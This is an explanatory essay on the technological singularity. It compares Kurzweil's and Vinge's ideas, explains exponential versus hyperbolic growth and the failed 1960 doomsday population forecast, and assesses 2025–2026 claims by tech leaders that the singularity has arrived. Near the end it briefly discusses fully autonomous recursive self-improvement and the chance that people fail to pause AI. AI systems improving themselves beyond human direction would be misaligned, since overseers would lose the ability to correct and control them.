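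Kurzweil's singularity is a slower event than Vinge's. On Kurzweil's timetable, human-level machines arrive in 2029, sixteen years before the singularity, although he also says that a computer that reaches human level "will necessarily soar past it". By Vinge's definition, the singularity would come when machines passed human level, perhaps soon after 2029, and Vinge's favourite bet was that it would be very sudden.

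Kurzweil is also far more willing to describe what follows the singularity. He admitted that when he wrote his first book in the 1980s, he found it hard to see past the arrival of superhuman machines. After two decades of thought, he decided that people can reason abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life afterwards. He predicted that tiny robots would reverse ageing and create virtual reality from inside the nervous system, and that intelligence would eventually spread through the universe.

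In Kurzweil's future, people survive by merging with their machines. The artificial part of each mind keeps growing while the biological part stays the same size, until the artificial part does most of the thinking. The superhuman minds would be "devoted servants" to anyone who refused enhancement, using only a trivial part of their powers for the job. Vinge expected no such service and thought human extinction possible. Kurzweil acknowledged that the singularity would also increase people's power to destroy, but he was confident that the machines would respect their makers because they would descend from human designs and human civilisation. Yudkowsky had given up this kind of assumption by the time he was working on Friendly AI.

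In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in California. The school, which awarded no degrees, taught executives and entrepreneurs to look for technologies that improve exponentially and might upend their industries. A manager can use that lesson without believing that anyone will ever build a superhuman mind, which Vinge considered essential to the singularity.

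### Why an exponential never reaches a singularity

A quantity *x* grows exponentially when its speed of growth, d*x*/d*t*, is proportional to its size, so that d*x*/d*t* = *rx* for some constant *r*. Its doubling time is constant, at about 0.69/*r*, and *x* is finite at every date.

An exponential curve has no special point, though Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. The place where the curve seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. Moving along the curve by one doubling time multiplies every value by two, so anyone who also halves the vertical scale gets exactly the same picture, with the bend in a new place.

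In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is proportional to the square of the size *x*, so d*x*/d*t* = *ax*², where *a* is a constant. When *x* doubles, it grows four times as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the next takes 5, then 2.5, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. With a constant doubling time of 10 years, the quantity would only quadruple in that time.

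| Years elapsed | Hyperbolic growth | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 17.5 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 20 | infinite | 4 |

Kurzweil's double exponential has a shrinking doubling time too, but it stays finite at every date, as he said. The formula he fitted to twentieth-century computers in 2001 gives about 10⁵⁰ calculations per second for $1,000 by around 2090. That is close to the most a one-kilogram computer could perform under the known laws of physics, according to an estimate by Seth Lloyd of MIT that Kurzweil cites. Yet Kurzweil wrote that same year that computing would not approach its physical limits in this century.

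A small change to Kurzweil's model would have produced a true mathematical singularity. He assumed that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so computing power grows exponentially. He called the first assumption conservative, because inventions usually multiply one another's effects. If each new piece of knowledge instead multiplies computing power by a fixed factor, computing power grows at a rate proportional to its square and becomes infinite at a definite date.

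Exponential growth is easily mistaken for growth that becomes infinite on a fixed date. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate would take 14 years, and the next 20 only 7. Bess, in *Appendix L*, continued the series with "and so on" and complained that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". If the steps kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But a rate of progress that doubles every decade gives steps of roughly 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which shrink more and more slowly and have no finite total.

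### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast concerned people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Students of animal populations usually assumed that crowding slows growth. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards and grow faster. They fitted this formula, where *N* is the population and *t* is the year:

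*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the hyperbola described above. The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day should not have been taken seriously. But the fit was good, with a typical error of about 7 per cent across nearly two thousand years. The authors calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. They wrote that our descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

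In 1960, *Science News* ran the headline "Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026". When the newspaper *El Cronista* retold the story much later, it called the predicted growth exponential, but exponential growth would not have produced a doomsday.

The formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, while the United Nations estimates about 6.2 billion. It gives 27 billion for 2020, when the true figure was under 8 billion. The world had about 8.3 billion people when the Friday came, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at a little over 10 billion later this century.

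The forecast failed because it required the population growth rate to keep rising. Instead the rate peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then fell, as couples in one country after another chose to have fewer children. The essay *1960* (Alexander, 2019) connects this fall with technology. More people had produced more inventions, and more inventions had supported more people, until the effect of inventions on population growth weakened.

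The failure took decades to show. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, notes that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994. By then the formula required growth of 3 per cent a year, about twice the real rate. Rapid growth in the 1960s and 1970s had carried the population above the curve, so the totals still seemed to support the theory after the feedback had stopped working. Alexander suggests that AI could restart the feedback, because money could then buy more researchers without anyone having more children.

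### Charts that point to the present

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart shows milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis gives years before the present and the vertical axis gives the time until the next milestone, both on logarithmic scales. The gaps shrink from two billion years between the first life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line.

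In September 2005 the journalist Kevin Drum, who agreed with Kurzweil about AI, extended the chart's line to August 2005. The extended line implied that inventions as important as agriculture or the computer should be arriving about once a week. Kelly (2006), in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, explained that such a chart places the singularity at the time the chart is drawn, so a person who drew it in 1800 would have found the singularity arriving in 1800.

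The chart looks more like von Foerster's hyperbola than an exponential. If each gap is a fixed fraction of the time left before some date, the gaps shrink to nothing at that date. Von Foerster and his colleagues estimated the date from their data, whereas Kurzweil's chart fixes it at the present by counting years backwards from today.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that one cannot validly extend a line on a graph whose time axis is logarithmic. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He added that the word "singularity" referred to a black hole's event horizon, not to infinity.

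But he also argued that smooth growth can have abrupt effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 computers in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, a doubling from 10 million to 20 million mattered to the whole world. This is a fair reply to Kelly, but it also means that the curve alone can't show where the important threshold is. Kurzweil at least tries to supply a threshold for human-level AI by estimating the brain's capacity, but he has nothing comparable for 2045.

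Critics also suspected Kurzweil of picking milestones to fit his curve. He answered with 15 lists from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration in all of them. This largely answers the charge of personal bias, but the compilers were all looking back from roughly the same time, so they may all have remembered recent events in more detail than old ones. Lists drawn up in 1800 or 1900 would be a better test.

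Two of the 15 lists came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who drew a different conclusion from such data. He argued that growth in nature follows S-curves and that the acceleration would give way to a slowdown. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also warned, in *The Singularity Is Far*, that apparent exponentials may be S-curves. Early data can rarely distinguish the two, because in the standard S-curve a quantity at 1 per cent of its ceiling grows only 1 per cent more slowly than an exponential would. Kurzweil replies that new technologies keep replacing old ones, so the total does not level off until it nears the limits of physics. Fitting curves to the past cannot show whether those replacements will keep coming, because that depends on engineering.

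### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked the software half of the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that Kurzweil's timetable needed scientific understanding of the brain to accelerate massively. They expected it to slow instead, because of what they called the "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make the next advance. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI requires a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent engineered from scratch, and they did not expect success by 2045.

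In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book. His reply, which *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reposted, compares technology to a gas. Physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas very well, even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. Kurzweil argued that the overall trend in technology is predictable in the same way, although single projects are not, and that Allen had confused the limits of one technology with the limits of the trend.

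The comparison works for the price of computing, where the successes and failures of many firms average out. It works less well for a particular discovery, such as how to make a machine reason, because there are not many such discoveries to average.

In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design is much simpler than the brain itself. He estimated that the human genome contains 30 to 100 million bytes of information after compression, and concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain. The estimate limits how much information the genome contributes to a brain, but scientists could still take a long time to work out what that information does.

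The language models of the 2020s came from Allen's third route. Engineers trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text without first understanding how the brain works. In 2001, Kurzweil had similarly suggested training neural networks and having computers read the world's literature, but he thought copying the brain's design was the most compelling approach.

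## What do those who say that the singularity has begun mean by it?

The people who build and sell language models began announcing the singularity in June 2025. By the end of 2026, six well-known technology leaders had said it had begun or was close, but they did not all mean the same thing by it.

### Altman's smooth curve

In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs the ChatGPT maker OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He did not explain what he meant by the event horizon. Fortune (2025) took it to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, but Altman claimed only "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which people use today's AI to help them build better AI. He also wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", so by his own account it did not yet exist, and by Vinge's definition the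 singularity was still in the future.

Altman's idea is much nearer to Kurzweil's. He described progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical to anyone facing forward and flat to anyone looking back. That describes an exponential well, but an exponential has no special point that humanity could be past. Nick Bostrom, one of the critics in the 1998 debate, has suggested a way to reconcile the curve with the event horizon. In an interview excerpted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he said that people may cross the horizon without noticing, as someone falling into a black hole would. This would explain why life in 2025 felt ordinary. But someone who falls into a black hole cannot get back out, and Altman gave no evidence that humanity had passed a point of no return.

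Other readers objected to the word "gentle". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing the essay but complained that it was meant to reassure people when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

Altman was more direct in July 2026, when he told Morse (2026), in *Sam Altman*, an episode of the podcast *Relentless*, that "We are now, like, in the singularity". He and his colleagues used to discuss this moment "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He still saw no single tipping point and called the process "one crazy exponential". OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public, as IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026) noted.

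On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Over eighteen months, he had described humanity as past the event horizon, then inside the singularity, then just before it. If progress is a smooth curve, none of these descriptions is better than the others.

### Musk, Hassabis and the founders of Stripe

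In January 2026 Elon Musk told Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, that "we have entered the technological singularity". Musk's AI company, xAI, had just raised $20 billion. LaPresse (2026) reported that he meant the moment at which AI surpasses human intelligence, "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". This meaning is closer to Vinge's than anything in Altman's essay, because it includes machines that surpass people.

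Musk has been wrong about this before. Electrek (2026) recalled that in 2024 he predicted that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area, would arrive by 2025, and that he later moved the date to 2026. By 31 January 2026 he had softened the claim to "Just the very early stages of the singularity", in a post that Fortune (2026) reproduced. He added that people use less than a billionth of the Sun's power. That may be relevant to how much industry could still grow, but it has no bearing on whether any machine is cleverer than a person.

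Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, which develops Google's AI models, made the most cautious statement. In May 2026 he told a company conference that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", although *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the phrase to a Stanford University podcast. According to IT之家, Hassabis expected a change 100 times greater than the Industrial Revolution. This prediction describes the size of the change but leaves open what kind of mind will cause it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, dismissed talk of a singularity as "made up", even though he profits from excitement about AI.

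On 19 August Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors. They called the singularity a fuzzy term, then wrote that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" and that Stripe had since "been operating on that basis" (Stripe 2026). Kahn quotes them as announcing that "the world had entered the singularity", which makes a working assumption sound like a discovery. They used the term to mean "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the rate at which people start companies. FT Alphaville quoted this passage and mocked its "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty", a little unfairly, since the Collisons had just called the term fuzzy.

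The Collisons had figures to support their claim. Kahn reports that new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50 per cent in a year, the biggest jump the company had seen, and that the number of firms incorporating through its Atlas service more than doubled. These increases could partly reflect Stripe's popularity with AI companies, since 88 per cent of the *Forbes* list of 50 leading AI firms use it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Census data, which aren't limited to Stripe's customers, show a smaller change. The number of one-person firms has risen by 20 per cent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms has stayed roughly flat. AI may well have caused the rise in one-person firms, but such a rise could happen without any intelligence greater than a human's.

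In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised readers to ignore such statements, partly because the executives had not defined the term. He was right that Altman's essay did not define it, but the Collisons explained in their letter what they meant. The most detailed declaration, which came in October, also included an explanation.

### Clark's lecture to the IMF

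On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark told economists and officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok that "The singularity is here". He published the text two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). Clark, a former journalist, co-founded the AI company Anthropic and runs its policy work. *Forbes* put his fortune at $15.5 billion in September 2026, according to 字母榜's profile *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026).

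Clark said that researchers and science-fiction authors had long expected AI to speed up science and technology until people struggled to follow. He called this "the singularity" and then quoted Vinge's 1993 essay. In November, in *Import AI 480*, he defined it more exactly as the period when scientific and technological progress outruns people's ability to "parse out and make sense of it".

This definition is close to the one in Stiegler's 1989 story, and Vinge rejected it when he found it in von Neumann. The Vinge sentence Clark quoted begins, "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Vinge thought the new minds were the singularity and the speed followed from them, whereas Clark defined the singularity by the speed. Kahn then told *Fortune*'s readers that Clark had been quoting Vinge's definition, which credited Vinge with an idea he had argued against.

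Clark also went some way towards claiming greater-than-human intelligence. He said AI was already better than the vast majority of the world's software engineers, and his best example came from physics. Physicists had written 50 unpublished research problems for a test called TheoPhysEval. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties, but it rejected several of the experts' answers as wrong. The experts checked, found subtle errors in their own calculations, and raised its score to 49 out of 50. Clark compared this to the moment in a film "when the teacher becomes the student". Suvrat Raju, a physicist who wrote about the results, knew of no individual who could solve a significant fraction of the problems unaided.

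Yet the future Clark described contains mostly human-like minds in enormous numbers. The world has about 10 million scientists, and he expected them to direct a billion virtual ones. He asked the audience to imagine thousands of copies of himself, each ready at once instead of after forty years. In Vinge's terms this is weak superhumanity at most. Clark came nearer to the strong kind when he said that AI would soon invent scientific equipment suited to its own ways of working, and asked whether people would need to understand it. He was less careful outside the lecture, whose published text does not contain the word "superintelligence". On a panel the day before, he complained that governments regulate toys more than "the literal superintelligence I work on at my day job", as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*.

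His economic argument does not depend on it. Countries have had to employ more and more researchers to make discoveries at the same rate, because good ideas are getting harder to find. Training a human researcher takes 10 or 15 years, but a company can start another AI researcher whenever it has a spare computer. If AI researchers are good enough, their numbers could more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

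The argument is weakest where progress depends on work outside a computer. Clark admitted that a large number of proposed drugs would be of little use if laboratories could test only a handful. Insilico Medicine, for example, used generative AI to create a lung drug called rentosertib. The first patient in its current trial received the drug in September, and the trial is to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks. A cleverer AI might have found the drug sooner, but the trial would still need those 52 weeks.

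### Has anyone created a greater-than-human mind?

In mathematics, the best systems of late 2026 do things that no person could. In October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 outstanding problems. Clark's lecture mentioned AI's part in solving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In November he reported that a startup called Physical Superintelligence had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. Scott Aaronson, who had once warned that apparent exponentials may be S-curves, was one of the two people who posed the conjecture. The system had a complete proof by the third day, and a computer program checked every step.

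The same kind of model does badly at things most people find easy. Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test by the companies Elorian and Scale AI, has 522 questions about what pictures and video clips imply, such as whether another book would fit in a bookcase. People get 93 per cent right and GPT-6 Astra gets 54 per cent, according to Clark. On Realtime-Bench, a set of games and web tasks in which delay matters, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 36 per cent. When the researchers paused the clock to let the models think, some scored closer to 70 or 80 per cent. Vinge's weak superhumanity depended on speed, but the models fail at Realtime-Bench tasks because they think too slowly.

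Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) that comparing human and machine intelligence makes no sense. "There is no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", they write, because human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, and AI has no such body. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AI in general is now smarter or less smart than people. But the objection does not apply to I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, which had to surpass people at everything and so would be ahead however anyone weighted the different abilities. By Good's standard, the bookcase questions alone show that nobody has built one yet.

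Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group set a different test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes him as saying that in a singularity AI would be "setting its own goals and intents" and able to sustain itself, and he saw neither. His observation is fair, but Vinge defined the singularity by how intelligent a mind is, not by whose goals it pursues. Two of Vinge's four routes involve computers joined to their human users, who would bring their own goals.

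### Is AI driving progress and building its successors?

Any acceleration should appear first in AI research, because most of its experiments run on computers and need no patients. Clark told the IMF that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. This shows that AI has changed how they work, but the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, since a good idea can make a program shorter.

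A test called TasteVal addresses the question more directly. P-Zero Research gave AI models and 24 experts from leading laboratories eight tasks typical of AI development, such as choosing training data, and measured how well each designed experiments and learned from the results. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, beat the experts by a margin equivalent to having 2.3 times as much computing power, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. The organisers also supplied the research problems, so the test did not measure the ability to choose one worth solving. Even so, the result persuaded Clark to expect "full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement without people, to become possible in 2027 instead of 2028.

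So Clark thought it was not yet possible. In December Altman, too, described full RSI as a button nobody had pressed, and he was not very confident that pressing it would go well for people.

Riemer and Peter think that today's systems cannot improve themselves at all. A language model's internal settings are fixed when its training ends, so it learns nothing from what it does afterwards. Bostrom sees "first stirrings" of self-improvement, but similarly complains that using current AI is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This is a real handicap, but it does not rule out Good's loop, because a machine can design a better one without changing itself, just as an engineer can design a better chip without changing their own brain. Riemer and Peter have a stronger argument when they say that people still start and run every round of training,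 which makes the present arrangement closer to what Vinge called intelligence amplification.

The economist Anton Korinek lists rapid progress "in fields other than AI" among the symptoms of a take-off, in slides on the Bank of England's website. That symptom is clear in mathematics but not yet in medicine. Altman admitted in December that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology when experiments are slow and data are scarce.

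### Do the old models still work?

Some forecasts have held up. In June 2025 Altman wrote that the next year would probably bring "systems that can figure out novel insights", and the mathematics of 2026 proved him right. Other forecasts expected progress to be much slower than it was. In 2016 researchers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center relied on a timetable by Hans Moravec, in which robots would reach the level of a mouse by 2030, a monkey by 2040 and a person by 2050. Clark judges that AI is already around the monkey level and approaching the human one. Anyone can correct a forecast that is more than a decade out by changing its dates, but Vinge was predicting a failure of forecasting that nobody could correct.

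The changes of slope in the trends are better evidence for a singularity. TasteVal's organisers found that the models' research skill grew slowly until about the end of 2025, then began doubling every three months, and the Collisons date the inflection they describe to almost the same time. An abrupt change of slope counts as a singularity in the loose mathematical sense that Vinge explained in 2005. Within a year, though, the organisers could fit a new trend to the models' progress and give its doubling time.

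Mathematicians may need months or years to work through OpenAI's papers. By Clark's definition, that backlog is a sign of the singularity. Vinge claimed that with strong superhumanity there would be thoughts people would never be able to understand, however long they had. But the backlog means only that people have not yet had time to read everything, and a patient mathematician can follow a valid proof one step at a time.

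Economic forecasts are even less reliable. Clark told the IMF that the annual output of the United States could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI learned to do a broad range of tasks by itself and spread quickly. In December Altman said that "GDP may go down" even as people's lives improved a great deal, because AI would make things so cheap. The two may expect much the same future, since a product whose price collapses adds less to GDP however much people enjoy it. But if Altman is right, GDP, the main measure of an economy, would fall while people grew richer, and economists would lose one of their basic models. The Collisons wrote in their August letter that the "world is becoming harder to predict" and gave this as a reason to keep Stripe private, Payments Dive reported.

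In the same December interview, Altman said that governments should limit how far AI's intelligence outstrips that of people, because he wanted people to remain able to "make good predictions about the future". He was treating the loss of foresight that Vinge described as a danger that people could still avoid. He did not think the limit had to last forever, "because I think people will get smarter", which is roughly what Moravec told Vinge in 1982.

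Clark also asked his audience for "restraint", and in September Anthropic had proposed that the leading companies agree on a way to pause. Vinge had thought that any such agreement would fail. Marcus takes the ability to pause as proof that no singularity has happened. He wrote that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to" and that greed is mainly what stops them. He is probably right that they can, but Vinge never denied that people would have this ability before the singularity. He said only that competition would keep them from using it.
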